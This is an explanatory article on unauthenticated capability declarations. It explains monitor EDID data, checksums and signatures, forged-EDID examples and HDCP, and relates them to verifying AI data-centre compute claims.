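# Unauthenticated capability declarations: from the VGA monitor to AI computing capacity

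## What is a hardware capability declaration, and what would make it trustworthy?

A hardware capability declaration is a statement about what a piece of equipment is or can do that comes from the equipment itself or its owner. For example, when someone plugs in a computer monitor, it sends the computer a block of data in a format named EDID (Extended Display Identification Data). This lists the resolutions the monitor supports, and the computer picks one. Data centre operators also make declarations when they state how many accelerators they have. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI training and use, such as a data-centre GPU. For instance, Reflection states in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it used about 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs for one stage of training its AI model Beam.

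In both cases, a declarer makes a statement and a relying party acts on it. With the monitor, the relying party is the host computer. With the data centre, it might be a customer who rents the chips, a regulator or an inspector. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document on how one machine can check the state of another, uses "relying party" in much the same sense. It also distinguishes trust, which is a choice the relying party makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system that may or may not inform the choice. A computer, for example, trusts its monitor without any evidence that the monitor is trustworthy.

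### The claims inside "capability"

Suppose an operator announces: "We have 20,000 top-end accelerators at this site." That sounds like one claim, but a relying party who wanted to check it would have to pull apart at least six:

1. **Identity:** which device this is (the model, and sometimes the individual unit).
2. **Specification:** what the maker's data sheet gives for that model.
3. **Delivered performance:** what the device achieves now, on real work.
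4. **Count:** how many such devices there are.
5. **Location:** where they are.
6. **Completeness:** whether the list leaves any out.

A monitor's declaration is almost entirely about identity and specification. The cable establishes count and location, because there is one monitor and it is at the other end. The operator's announcement involves all six, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. The chips may be genuine and the data sheet accurate, while half of the 20,000 are in another country. Or all 20,000 may be where the operator says they are, while it has another 30,000 undeclared chips across town.

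Completeness differs from the others because it concerns devices that are not on the list. Someone could inspect every listed chip and learn nothing about an unlisted one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its framework around this distinction. It uses "declared" to mean self-reported, and it separates checking the declared uses of computing power from ruling out undeclared uses. Ruling them out involves two searches, since the undeclared work might run in a known data centre or on chips that nobody else has found.

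### Peak and delivered throughput

Specification and delivered performance need more care than the rest because people quote both in FLOP/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Modern accelerators run at hundreds or thousands of TFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP/s). Peak throughput is the rate listed on the chip's specification sheet, and delivered throughput is the rate the chip achieves on a real task.

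Even the peak figure depends on the kind of arithmetic assumed. NVIDIA's figure for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs is 360,000 TFLOP/s, or 5,000 per GPU. This is the "sparse" figure, which assumes that half the numbers in one of the inputs are zeros, arranged so that the chip can skip them. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that the peak for ordinary "dense" arithmetic is half as high, 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU. The peak also depends on the number format, since a chip does more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. Two people can therefore read the same data sheet honestly and get figures that differ by a factor of two or more.

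The gap between peak and delivered throughput is larger still. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* uses 2,250 TFLOP/s as the dense peak of a B300 GPU in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Beam's pretraining, the long first stage of training, reached 21% of that peak (roughly 470 TFLOP/s per chip), or 18% (roughly 405 TFLOP/s) averaged over the training steps.

Engineers call this ratio model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the usual definition:

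MFU = (tokens per second × operations needed per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s

Suppose a chip with a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s processes 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for a model that needs 100 billion operations per token. The chip delivers 300 TFLOP/s, so its MFU is 30%. Chips spend a lot of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so the unused 70% is not a sign of a fault or fraud. A GPU's own activity meter can read high even during these waits.

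The numerator of MFU is measured, but the denominator usually comes from a declaration. In *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that train and run language models, the software reads the hardware model and the number of accelerators from a descriptive file that accompanies each recorded run. It then looks up the peak for that model and multiplies it by the number of accelerators. If the file for the chip above named a model with twice the real peak, the MFU would come out at 15% instead of 30%. Anyone reading the result would probably blame inefficient software and miss the false entry.

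### Overstatement and understatement

A declarer can overstate or understate its capacity. A seller of computing time has a motive to overstate, since customers pay more for faster chips. A company has a motive to understate if its legal duties begin above a certain amount of computing power.

Catching a seller who overstates a machine's capability requires a different check from catching an owner who understates it. A relying party can detect overstatement by giving the machine a job that requires its declared speed and seeing whether it falls short. This test does little against understatement, because a fast chip can always run slowly and because the easiest way to understate is to leave some chips off the list, so they are never tested.

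### Checksum and signature

Many false declarations are accidental. Electrical noise on a cable can turn a 0 into a 1, or a memory chip can wear out. Engineers have a simple check for such errors called a checksum, a number that the sender computes from the data by a public rule and sends along with it.

A sender transmitting the numbers 4, 7 and 2 can add a check digit that brings the total to a multiple of ten. The three numbers add up to 13, so the check digit is 7 and the total is 20. If noise turns the first 7 into a 1, the total drops to 14 and the receiver can detect the error. The EDID block ends with a checksum of this kind. Such a check misses some accidental errors, such as two numbers swapping places, and any mistake the sender made before computing it.

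A checksum also doesn't protect against deliberate changes. Someone who wants the 7 to be a 9 can change it, add up the new numbers to get 15, and write 5 as the extra digit, which makes the total 20 again. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, notes that an attacker who can change the data can also change the checksum to match, so the checksum itself needs cryptographic protection. One way to protect it is to use a keyed hash, a checksum that takes a secret key to compute. But the sender and receiver must share the key, so the hash can't prove to a third party that the sender wrote the message, because the receiver could have forged it.

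A digital signature removes that problem by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key, which is the only key that can make the signature, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described one such scheme, RSA, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. They stressed that the recipient of a signed message can convince a judge of who signed it, as well as being personally convinced.

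### A signature small enough to do by hand

Let the public key be the number n = 33 together with the exponent 3, and let the private key be the exponent 7. In practice the signer works on a digest of the message, a short number that a public rule computes from the whole text. Suppose the digest of some declaration is 4.

To sign, the declarer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature, which the declarer sends with the declaration.

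To check the signature, the relying party recomputes the digest and gets 4. It then raises the signature, 16, to the public exponent, 3, to get 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. The two numbers match, so the signature is valid.

Now suppose somebody alters the declaration in transit, and the digest of the altered text is 5. The original signature still yields 4, so the check fails. To pass it, the forger would need to attach 14 as the signature, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. The signer could compute 14 directly as the remainder of 5⁷, but everybody else has to search for it.

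The exponents 3 and 7 undo each other because their product, 21, is one more than 20. The 20 comes from the prime factors of 33, which are 3 and 11. Subtracting one from each and multiplying gives 2 × 10 = 20. By a theorem of Euler's, raising a number below 33 to the 21st power and dividing by 33 leaves the original number as the remainder. Rivest and colleagues state the rule for any primes p and q, which is that the product of the two exponents must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).

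Anyone who can split n into its primes can work out the private exponent and break the scheme, and 33 is easy to split. A forger could also try every possible signature, since there are so few. Real keys use far larger numbers. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, lists the two 135-digit primes of a 270-digit (896-bit) challenge number, which Weis factored in September 2026 with Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) gives 2,048 bits as the minimum for keys in use, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, says conventional computers still cannot factor numbers of that size.

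Many systems use signature schemes other than RSA, but a signature serves the relying party in the same way in all of them, as long as the underlying mathematics holds. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the affected schemes. According to the statement, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not apply to US standards institute NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

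### Whose key, and how old an answer?

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed this exact data, but it doesn't show who that holder is. An impostor can generate a new key pair, sign a false declaration and hand over the public key, and the signature will verify.

The remedy is a certificate, a signed statement in which a third party vouches that a given public key belongs to a given name or device. For hardware, the natural third party is the manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer's certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the device. The relying party then needs someone to vouch for the manufacturer's key, which may involve another certificate. Shirey uses the term "certification path" for a series of certificates in which each supplies the key for checking the signature on the next.

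The path starts at a root of trust, a key or component that the relying party trusts without proof. One definition in NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry reads "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." Because no further signature authenticates the root key, the relying party has to get it by some other route, such as a meeting in person, and decide whether to trust its owner. Two relying parties may well decide differently, in which case a path that satisfies one is useless to the other.

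A correctly signed report can also be out of date. Suppose an accelerator signs a true report in January, and its owner sells the accelerator in March. When an inspector asks for a report in June, the former owner can send the one from January, whose signature and certificate are still valid. To prevent this, the inspector first sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the device must include in the data it signs. January's report cannot contain a number that the inspector drew in June. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The signed values may be much older, such as readings the device took at startup and stored.

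A signed statement can still be false. If the operator with the 20,000 accelerators signs that number with its own certified key, over a fresh nonce, the relying party learns that this operator is making the claim today and cannot later deny having made it. That is useful if lying carries a penalty, but it doesn't verify the number of chips. A key inside each chip would help the relying party identify the chip and find the right data sheet. The relying party would still have to observe the chips working to determine their delivered throughput, and signatures from the listed chips would not reveal any that the operator left out.

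## How does a monitor tell a computer what it can display?

A monitor declares what it can display in a block of 128 bytes, which is far smaller than a data centre's declaration. The computer reads the block over two wires in the video cable. The block ends with a one-byte checksum and has no signature. Before 1994, monitors provided even less information, identifying themselves by which pins of the plug they connected to ground.

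### Identification by grounded pins

IBM introduced the VGA connector in 1987 with its PS/2 computers. The connector has 15 pins in three rows. Pins 1 to 3 carry the red, green and blue parts of the picture as varying voltages, and pins 13 and 14 carry pulses that mark the start of each line and each frame. IBM reserved pins 4, 11, 12 and 15 for identifying the monitor.

In the best-documented scheme, a colour monitor connected pin 11 to ground and a monochrome monitor grounded pin 12. A colour monitor that could show 1,024 × 768 pixels also grounded pin 4. If the computer found all the pins open, it assumed that no monitor was connected.

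Four pins can distinguish at most 16 cases. Some schemes obtained 16 bits by switching the two sync signals on and off and reading the four pins in each of the four combinations. Even 16 bits are too few for a list of resolutions and refresh rates. The Video Electronics Standards Association (VESA, 2007) writes in its *Enhanced Display Data Channel Standard* that the early schemes carried very little information about what a display could do.

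### The data channel

VESA published its replacement, DDC (Display Data Channel), in August 1994. The standard defined the 128-byte EDID block and a way to send it along the VGA cable. VESA's *Enhanced Extended Display Identification Data Standard* (2006) lists the block's revisions: 1.0 in 1994, 1.1 in 1996, 1.2 in 1997, 1.3 in 1999 and 1.4 in 2006. They all share the same core, so software written for one revision can interpret most of another.

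In the simpler mode of the original DDC, called DDC1, the monitor sent its block repeatedly on pin 12 without waiting for a request. It sent one bit per vertical sync pulse, which normally meant one bit per frame. At 60 frames a second, the 1,024 bits of a block took about 17 seconds to send. Few monitors used DDC1, and VESA removed it from the standard in 1999.

DDC2B, the mode that became widely used, lets the computer request the data. It uses I2C (Inter-Integrated Circuit), a two-wire link between chips that Philips invented in 1982 for use inside television sets. Pin 12 became the data wire and pin 15 the clock wire. The computer pulses the clock wire, and the data wire carries one bit per pulse. Resistors hold both wires at a high voltage, and a device sends a 0 by pulling the data wire low.

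On the PS/2, pin 9 was a mechanical key, with a blocked hole in the socket and no pin in the plug. DDC turned it into a five-volt supply, so a current VGA cable probably won't fit an original PS/2. VESA's 2007 standard requires the plastic of a DDC-capable socket on the computer to be royal blue, so the colour is itself a small capability declaration.

### One read, step by step

Programmers write bytes in hexadecimal, which counts in sixteens and uses the letters A to F as digits for 10 to 15. A byte is written as two digits, often followed by an "h" to mark the notation. So 4Ch is 4 × 16 + 12 = 76, and the largest byte, FFh, is 255.

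Ken Shirriff, in *Reading a VGA monitor's configuration data with I2C and a PocketBeagle*, cut a VGA cable in half, wired it to a tiny Linux computer and read the EDID block of an ASUS VE228 monitor. Shirriff also recorded the voltages on the wires during a read of a single byte:

1. The host sends the address 50h, which belongs to the chip that holds the EDID block, and adds a bit that means "write".
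2. The host sends 26h, the position of the byte it wants.
3. The host sends 50h again, this time with a bit that means "read".
4. The chip sends back 71h.

The "write" in the first step sets the position for the read without changing the stored data. An I2C address has seven bits, and the read/write bit makes an eighth, so 50h is sent as A0h for a write and A1h for a read. VESA's standards use the eight-bit numbers, which confuses people who encounter both forms. The developer notes for Nouveau, a project that writes open-source Linux drivers for NVIDIA graphics cards, list both.

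Byte 26h encodes the width of a supported picture. The monitor returns the value 71h, which is 113 in decimal. VESA's rule is to add 31 and multiply by 8, which gives 1,152 pixels. The next byte has the value 4Fh, which encodes the picture's aspect ratio (4:3) and refresh rate (75 Hz). Together, the two bytes declare that the monitor supports 1,152 × 864 pixels at 75 Hz.

The chip moves to the next position after each byte it sends, so the host can start at position 0 and read all 128 bytes in order. At I2C's standard speed of 100,000 bits per second, this takes about a hundredth of a second.

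### A chip that answers while the screen is off

The computer supplies the five volts on pin 9, which power the memory chip. As Shirriff points out, the computer can therefore read the block even when the monitor is unplugged from the wall. VESA's 2007 standard requires this, and the display must be able to provide its EDID within 20 milliseconds of the supply appearing. A display may draw up to 50 milliamps from the pin while switched off, but only 1 milliamp while on, because it should then be using its own power.

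VESA wanted people to be able to switch on the computer and the monitor in either order. It also had in mind the many organisations that run software at night to collect the product type and serial number of every device. That software would miss a monitor that didn't respond when switched off.

The host reads data that the manufacturer stored in the chip. The exchange does not test the panel's pixels or refresh rates, so a VE228 with a smashed panel would return the same 128 bytes as a new one, provided the chip still worked.

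Some monitors don't send their EDID when a computer requests it. Nouveau's notes describe a cathode-ray monitor whose data channel stopped responding in a low-power state. A voltmeter showed that the five volts were present on the connector, so the fault lay with the monitor. The notes warn driver writers not to rely on displays to supply their EDID on demand, so a missing reply doesn't prove that no monitor is connected.

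### The 128 bytes

The table below shows the block's layout and its contents in Shirriff's VE228. A "timing" fully specifies a video mode by giving its width, height and refresh rate, and the pauses between lines and frames.

| Bytes | Contents | In the VE228 |
|---|---|---|
| 00h–07h | Fixed header, by which software recognises the block | 00, six times FF, 00 |
| 08h–09h | Maker, as three letters | ACI |
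| 0Ah–0Bh | Product code | 8954 |
| 0Ch–0Fh | Serial number (optional) | 01 01 01 01 |
| 10h–11h | Week and year of manufacture | Week 18 of 2015 |
| 12h–13h | EDID version and revision | 1.3 |
| 14h–18h | Type of input, screen size and other basic features | Analogue, 48 × 27 cm |
| 19h–22h | Exact shades of the screen's red, green, blue and white | Red at (0.637, 0.351), and so on |
| 23h–25h | Established timings: one bit for each of 17 older modes, plus seven spare bits for the maker | 14 modes |
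| 26h–35h | Standard timings: up to eight more modes, two bytes each | Seven modes |
| 36h–47h | Preferred timing, in full detail | 1,920 × 1,080 at 60 Hz |
| 48h–7Dh | Three 18-byte slots for further timings or other facts | Range limits, name, serial number |
| 7Eh | Number of extension blocks that follow | 0 |
| 7Fh | Checksum | BB |

The format stores the maker's three-letter code in two bytes. Each letter takes five bits, with A as 1 and Z as 26, and the remaining bit is always 0. The VE228's two bytes, 04 and 69, split into 1, 3 and 9, which spell ACI, for Asus Computer International. When VESA wrote the 2006 standard, manufacturers had to apply to Microsoft for these codes. But the block contains no proof that the company holding the code wrote the two bytes.

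The VE228 has two serial numbers. One is the four-byte number 01 01 01 01, which looks like filler. The other, F4LMQS128546, is text in the last of the 18-byte slots. VESA intends the four-byte number to be used to distinguish monitors of the same model, but makes it optional. Software that reads only the four-byte number may be unable to tell one VE228 from another.

A program can also misread an accurate declaration. Shirriff's decoding program printed 2008 as the year of manufacture, but the correct year is 2015. The year byte is 19h, or 25 in decimal, and VESA's 2006 standard counts years from 1990.

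#### The preferred timing

The first 18-byte slot holds the timing that gives the best picture. VESA lets the manufacturer define "best". On a flat panel, this timing usually matches the panel's own grid of pixels.

In the VE228's preferred timing, each line has 1,920 visible pixels followed by a pause lasting 280 pixels, and each frame has 1,080 visible lines followed by a pause lasting 45 lines. A full frame therefore lasts as long as 2,200 × 1,125 = 2,475,000 pixels. Cathode-ray tubes needed the pauses to return the beam, and the format still includes them.

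The refresh rate has to be calculated from the pixel clock, which the slot gives in units of 10,000 pixels per second. The two bytes are 02 and 3A, with the less significant one first, so the number is 3A02h, or 14,850. The pixel clock is therefore 148.5 million pixels per second, and dividing by 2,475,000 total pixels per frame gives 60 frames per second.

#### The range limits

The VE228's second slot gives the monitor's limits, which are 50 to 76 frames per second, 30,000 to 83,000 lines per second and at most 170 million pixels per second. The preferred timing is within all three, at 60 frames, 67,500 lines and 148.5 million pixels per second.

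These limits are the part of the block where a mistake could cause physical damage. VESA warns that a timing outside them may trigger a protective "out of range" error or may damage the display. If the display has declared limits, the host must always check a timing against them before applying it.

### The checksum

Under section 3.11 of the 2006 standard, the manufacturer chooses the last byte so that all 128 bytes add up to a multiple of 256. The host must add up the bytes and check that the sum is a multiple of 256. If it is, the contents are "probably valid", according to the standard.

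Shirriff prints the VE228's block in eight rows of 16 bytes. The rows add up to 1,927, 1,134, 1,633, 1,204, 758, 640, 714 and 950, for a total of 8,960. This is 35 × 256, so the block passes the checksum.

The rule catches every error that affects a single byte. A byte runs from 0 to 255, so changing one byte changes the total by at least 1 and at most 255. No number in that range is a multiple of 256, so the remainder can't return to zero. For example, if noise flips the top bit of the byte at offset 4Eh, its value goes from 76 to 204. The total rises to 9,088, which leaves a remainder of 128, so the host detects the error.

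Errors in two bytes can cancel out, which happens about once in 255 times if both bytes change at random. A block of random data passes the checksum about once in 256 times, because exactly one of the 256 possible values of the last byte gives the right total, whatever the first 127 bytes add up to.

A host can detect invalid data much more reliably by checking the header as well as the checksum. The chance that random data starts with the right eight bytes and also passes the checksum is less than one in a billion trillion. Checking the header also rejects a block of all zeros, which passes the checksum because its bytes add up to zero.

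When the check fails, VESA's 2007 standard suggests that the host either try again or fall back to a default. On Windows computers, the basic mode is 640 × 480 pixels at 60 Hz, which every monitor that meets VESA's plug-and-play rules must support.

### A false block that passes

None of this protects against a deliberate change. Suppose someone wants the VE228 to declare a maximum refresh rate of 144 Hz. Byte 4Eh holds the current maximum, 76 (4C in hexadecimal). Changing it to 144 (90) adds 68 to the total. The forger then subtracts 68 from the checksum byte, which goes from 187 (BB) to 119 (77). The total is 8,960 again, so the host accepts the block.

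This forgery wouldn't achieve much, though, because it only raises a ceiling. The block still lists no 144 Hz mode, and the limits on lines and pixels per second still rule out a full-size picture at that speed. At 144 Hz, the monitor's preferred picture needs 1,125 × 144 = 162,000 lines and 356.4 million pixels per second. To make the whole declaration consistent, the forger has to change five bytes and then the checksum:

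| Byte | Meaning | True value | False value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36h, 37h | Pixel clock of the preferred timing | 02 3A (148.5 MHz) | 38 8B (356.4 MHz) |
| 4Eh | Maximum frames per second | 4C (76) | 90 (144) |
| 50h | Maximum lines per second | 53 (83,000) | A2 (162,000) |
| 51h | Maximum pixel clock | 11 (170 MHz) | 24 (360 MHz) |
| 7Fh | Checksum | BB | 8E |

The new total is 9,216, or 36 × 256. A host that follows the standard exactly would now read a preferred mode of 1,920 × 1,080 at 144 Hz, confirm that it is within the declared limits, and send it. The checks all compare one part of the block with another, and the forger wrote all the parts. The panel is still as slow as before, so the user would probably see an error message or a black screen.

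The forger also needs a way to write the false bytes to the chip. VESA's 2007 standard lets the manufacturer decide whether a display accepts writes to the EDID memory over the cable. Some displays evidently do, because a reader commenting on Shirriff's article described fixing an old monitor that didn't work properly with a 2010 Mac Mini. The reader copied out the monitor's EDID, edited the bytes and wrote them back with a program running under DOS. A forger could use the same procedure.

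### What the standard asks of the host

The 2006 standard requires hosts to "read and properly handle" the data that a display provides. Besides the checksum and the range limits, this includes an order of preference. The host starts with the preferred timing, then tries any other detailed timings, the standard timings, the established timings, and finally the basic mode. If the display's data is accurate, the user gets the best picture without using a menu.

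The standard also covers hosts that support an older revision of EDID than the display uses. For example, a computer that supports only revision 1.3 must decode a monitor's revision 1.4 block by the 1.3 rules and ignore whatever it doesn't recognize. VESA accepts that this may cause some errors, but plug and play still has to work. Above all, the host must never shut down a connected video output because the display's EDID is newer than the host fully supports.

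Such an error could occur with the VE228. Two of its standard timings, 1,440 × 900 and 1,680 × 1,050, encode their aspect ratio as the bit pair 00, which means 16:10 from revision 1.3 on but meant 1:1 in earlier revisions. A computer that supported only revision 1.2 would misread the timings as 1,440 × 1,440 and 1,680 × 1,680 pixels at 60 Hz.

A host that checked the range limits would reject both modes. At 60 Hz, 1,440 lines per frame come to 86,400 lines per second even before adding the pauses, and the VE228's limit is 83,000. Comparing one part of a declaration with another is a good way to find honest mistakes, but it fails against a careful forger.

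When a monitor's declaration makes only partial sense, VESA tells the host to carry on with the parts it can read, because a user with a blank screen can't easily fix anything. An inspector who receives such a declaration, by contrast, has a reason to stop and ask questions.

### DVI, HDMI, DisplayPort and DisplayID

VGA is mostly obsolete, but the connectors that replaced it have the same data channel. DVI has the DDC clock on pin 6, data on pin 7 and the five-volt supply on pin 14. The ordinary HDMI connector uses pins 15, 16 and 18 for these. The host still sends A0h and a position, then A1h, and the chip returns its stored bytes. The same wires can also carry the key exchange for HDCP, a copy-protection scheme for video.

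A monitor can hold more than one declaration. If its DVI connector accepts both analogue and digital signals, it needs a separate EDID block for each signal type. The host receives the block that matches the active input.

Televisions and newer monitors often need more than 128 bytes to describe their capabilities. Byte 7Eh gives the number of extension blocks, which are also 128 bytes long and have their own checksums. The host addresses the chip's memory with a single byte, so it can reach only 256 bytes, enough for the base block and one extension. In 1999 VESA added a segment pointer, a number that the host sends first to choose among 128 segments of 256 bytes each. This raised the maximum to 32,768 bytes.

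DisplayPort drops the I2C wires from the cable and sends the same messages over its auxiliary channel, a separate pair of wires for control data. At the computer's end, the DisplayPort transmitter responds to the graphics chip as if it were the monitor's memory. The receiver in the monitor converts the messages back into I2C and reads the real memory as if it were the computer. VESA's 2007 standard notes that neither the graphics chip nor the memory can detect the transmitter and receiver between them. This helps compatibility, but it also means that the graphics chip cannot determine what is on the far side of the connector from a correct response at address 50h.

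In December 2007 VESA published DisplayID, an alternative to the EDID format. EDID was developed around cathode-ray tubes and has a fixed layout. DisplayID is not tied to any type of screen, and manufacturers build a variable-length declaration from the blocks that suit each product.

VESA expected EDID and DisplayID to coexist for some time, and it set rules to keep old computers working. If a display has both, EDID stays at the usual address, A0h, and DisplayID goes to A4h. A display with only DisplayID stores it at A0h, and VESA warns manufacturers that plug and play will then fail on any host that expects EDID there. Each section of a DisplayID declaration ends with a checksum, as an EDID block does.

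## Why does the display channel work without authentication?

When VESA designed DisplayID, thirteen years after EDID, it changed almost everything about the layout but kept the checksum and added no signature. Computers still act on whatever a monitor declares. This seldom causes trouble, because an unauthenticated declaration is good enough when four conditions hold:

1. Both sides want the declaration to be true.
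2. A false declaration soon shows.
3. Acting on a false declaration does little harm.
4. The relying party can fall back on something else or overrule the declaration.

These conditions are an inference from how displays work, and the designers may not have had them in mind. VESA's two stated objectives for the EDID standard are to support plug and play as VESA and Microsoft define it, and to provide compact data from which a computer can configure its graphics. Neither objective concerns forgery, and the standard contains no explanation for the lack of a signature. The designers may have considered the risk and dismissed it, or they may never have considered it.

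Lack of space would have been reason enough to leave out a signature. An RSA signature is as long as the key's modulus, so a 2,048-bit key produces a 256-byte signature, twice the size of the whole EDID block. A signature stored at the factory would also have proved little, since a forger could copy a good monitor's block, including the signature, into a bad monitor.

### Both sides want the truth

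A manufacturer wants buyers to get a sharp picture as soon as they plug the monitor in. The buyer, who usually owns the computer too, wants the same thing. Neither gains anything if the block lists a mode that the panel can't show. (A dishonest seller might, but the victim would be the buyer.)

A shared interest in the truth doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the questions and answers at the back of VESA's 2006 standard show. One questioner asks whether "support" for a mode means that the monitor has a preset for it or only that it can handle it. VESA intends the word to mean that the user shouldn't have to adjust the picture, but acknowledges that manufacturers have interpreted it differently. Another questioner wants to fill the unused slots with junk, which VESA forbids. A third finds it "a bit of trouble" to update the year of manufacture every year. A signature would fix none of these problems,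 because a careless manufacturer would sign an inaccurate block.

### A false declaration soon shows

Plugging in a monitor tests its declaration. If the declaration overstates what the panel can do, the user sees a black screen or an error message within seconds. The computer can't detect what the screen shows, so this check depends on a person in front of it.

Understatement is harder to spot. Many laptop-sized panels have 1,366 × 768 pixels, but EDID's two-byte standard timings can only express widths that are multiples of eight. The nearest such width below 1,366 is 1,360, which gives 765 lines at an aspect ratio of 16:9. The detailed timings can express 1,366 exactly, but some graphics drivers used only the standard ones. Those drivers produced a picture with black bars about three pixels wide, which many people would never notice. VESA also says that some displays may support a higher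 resolution than their base block indicates, in which case the computer can't determine the maximum.

Some false entries have no visible effect. A monitor with the wrong year of manufacture or a filler serial number displays the same picture as one with the right values. Probably only people who keep an inventory would care, and they can read the label on the back.

### The harm is small

A false EDID usually causes a few minutes of annoyance, but it can also lead the host to send a timing that could damage the display. The host's check against the range limits doesn't help if the limits are false, and VESA notes that nothing else in the EDID gives them reliably. The only remaining protection is then the monitor's own "out of range" mode, if it has one.

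The harm from a false declaration also depends on who is using the screen. A wrong colour value matters little to someone writing letters, but it matters more to a hospital that reads scans on its monitors. The hospital therefore has a good reason to measure its screens instead of relying on 128 stored bytes.

### The user can fall back or overrule

As a last resort, the host can use the basic mode of 640 × 480 pixels. This mode doesn't depend on the declaration, so the host can use it even if the monitor's block is corrupt or missing. The picture is coarse, with 307,200 pixels, about 15% of the number on a 1,920 × 1,080 screen.

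The fallback isn't quite universal, since VESA notes that some manufacturers outside the Windows world chose a different basic mode, but hosts do use this kind of default. *HDMI* (Davis, 2012), a paper on the security of display connections, gives the example of KVM switches, which let several computers share one keyboard, screen and mouse. Some of these switches can't pass on the EDID, so the host can't determine anything about the screen and may assume a generic monitor and use "safe" settings.

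### False declarations that people want

A computer's owner can also override the monitor's list of supported resolutions. Mac owners can use programs such as SwitchResX to define resolutions that the monitor doesn't list. On Windows, users of some graphics drivers have had to edit the registry to do the same. An override affects only one computer and doesn't change the monitor's memory chip, so it is easy to undo.

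People sometimes go further and declare a monitor that doesn't exist. A computer without a screen may turn off its graphics output or offer only a low resolution, which makes it harder to operate over a network. An emulator plug, or dummy plug, solves this problem. It contains a memory chip with an EDID block and sets the "hot plug" pin, which the computer uses to detect that something is connected. The computer then produces a picture as if a monitor were attached, as its owner intended.

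KVM switches can do something similar. Davis notes that some generate their own EDID, which may not suit the real display. Passing every request through to the display instead can make the computer detect the display again or make the display go in and out of power-saving mode.

If computers required an EDID signed by the manufacturer, all these tools would stop working unless the owner could turn the check off. A user whose monitor had a faulty EDID block would have to wait for the manufacturer to issue a corrected one, even if the monitor was ten years old. Leaving EDID unauthenticated therefore helps users and keeps costs down.

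### When the data itself is dangerous

A false refresh rate does harm only if the computer acts on it. But the software that reads the block can have bugs, and a block that exploits one could do damage before the computer chooses a picture mode.

Davis begins with a visitor to a meeting room who plugs a laptop into a video cable that disappears through a hole in the table. The cable presumably leads to the projector, but the visitor has no way of knowing. The laptop's driver immediately reads and interprets data from whatever is at the other end, although most people think of a video socket as an output. Davis found that this happens with VGA, DVI, HDMI and DisplayPort, and that malicious data could compromise the laptop. The parts of the format that Davis considers risky include an optional extension block with names of varying length, which a badly written driver may mishandle.

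None of the four conditions holds here: the attacker doesn't want an honest exchange, a successful attack needn't show on the screen, the harm could extend to everything on the laptop, and falling back to 640 × 480 doesn't help once the driver has been compromised. The checksum doesn't stop the attacker either.

A signature would give the driver only limited protection against a malformed block. The driver would have to parse the signature and any certificate before it could verify them, and the parsing code might have bugs of its own. A licensed manufacturer could also sign a malformed block by mistake. The direct remedy is for the driver to check every length and value in the block before using it, whoever wrote the block.

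Another remedy is to block all data from the display. Hackaday's *HDMI Is An Attack Surface, So Here’s An HDMI Firewall* (2022) describes a small adapter that passes the picture but leaves HDMI's other wires unconnected. This also disconnects the display's memory chip, so the adapter has its own, which the owner programs in advance with the display's details. The computer is safer because it reads the EDID from this chip instead of from the display.

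### A licence check on the same wires

The industry did add authentication to the display channel, but to prevent copying. DVI carries a digital picture, so a recorder connected in place of a monitor could make a perfect copy of a film. With HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection), the sender, such as a computer or disc player, checks that the receiver is licensed to show protected video and then encrypts the picture.

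Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (17 February 2000) defines version 1.0 of HDCP, which the company licenses to manufacturers. The protocol uses the same two I2C wires that carry the EDID, with the EDID chip at address A0h and the HDCP circuit at 74h. The source and monitor exchange identifiers, a random number, responses and status flags. None of these values contains any part of the EDID, so HDCP doesn't authenticate it. A licensed monitor with a forged 144 Hz block in its EDID would still pass HDCP authentication.

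In version 1, the licensing body gives each device 40 secret keys and a public identifier. Each key is 56 bits long. The identifier has 40 bits, of which exactly 20 are ones, so there are about 138 billion possible identifiers. The check runs as follows:

1. The sender transmits its identifier and a fresh random number, and the receiver replies with its own identifier.
2. Each device adds up 20 of its own secret keys, choosing those whose positions match the ones in the other device's identifier.
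3. If both sets of keys came from the licensing body, the two totals are the same, although neither device has revealed a key.
4. The receiver uses its total and the random number to compute a 16-bit response, and the sender compares this with its own result.

An unlicensed receiver could pass the last step by chance about once in 65,536 attempts. The sender repeats the comparison roughly every two seconds while the video plays, so a receiver that passed by chance would soon fail.

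The protocol also covers repeaters, such as an amplifier between a disc player and a television. A repeater must report the identifiers of all the devices connected to it, and it adds a hash that includes a shared secret. The hash shows that nobody altered the list on the way to the sender, but not that the repeater included every device. For that, the sender relies on the manufacturer having followed its licence terms.

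### The master key

The totals match because the licensing body computes every device's keys from one matrix of 40 rows and 40 columns. The matrix holds 1,600 numbers of seven bytes each, or 11,200 bytes, and the whole system depended on keeping them secret.

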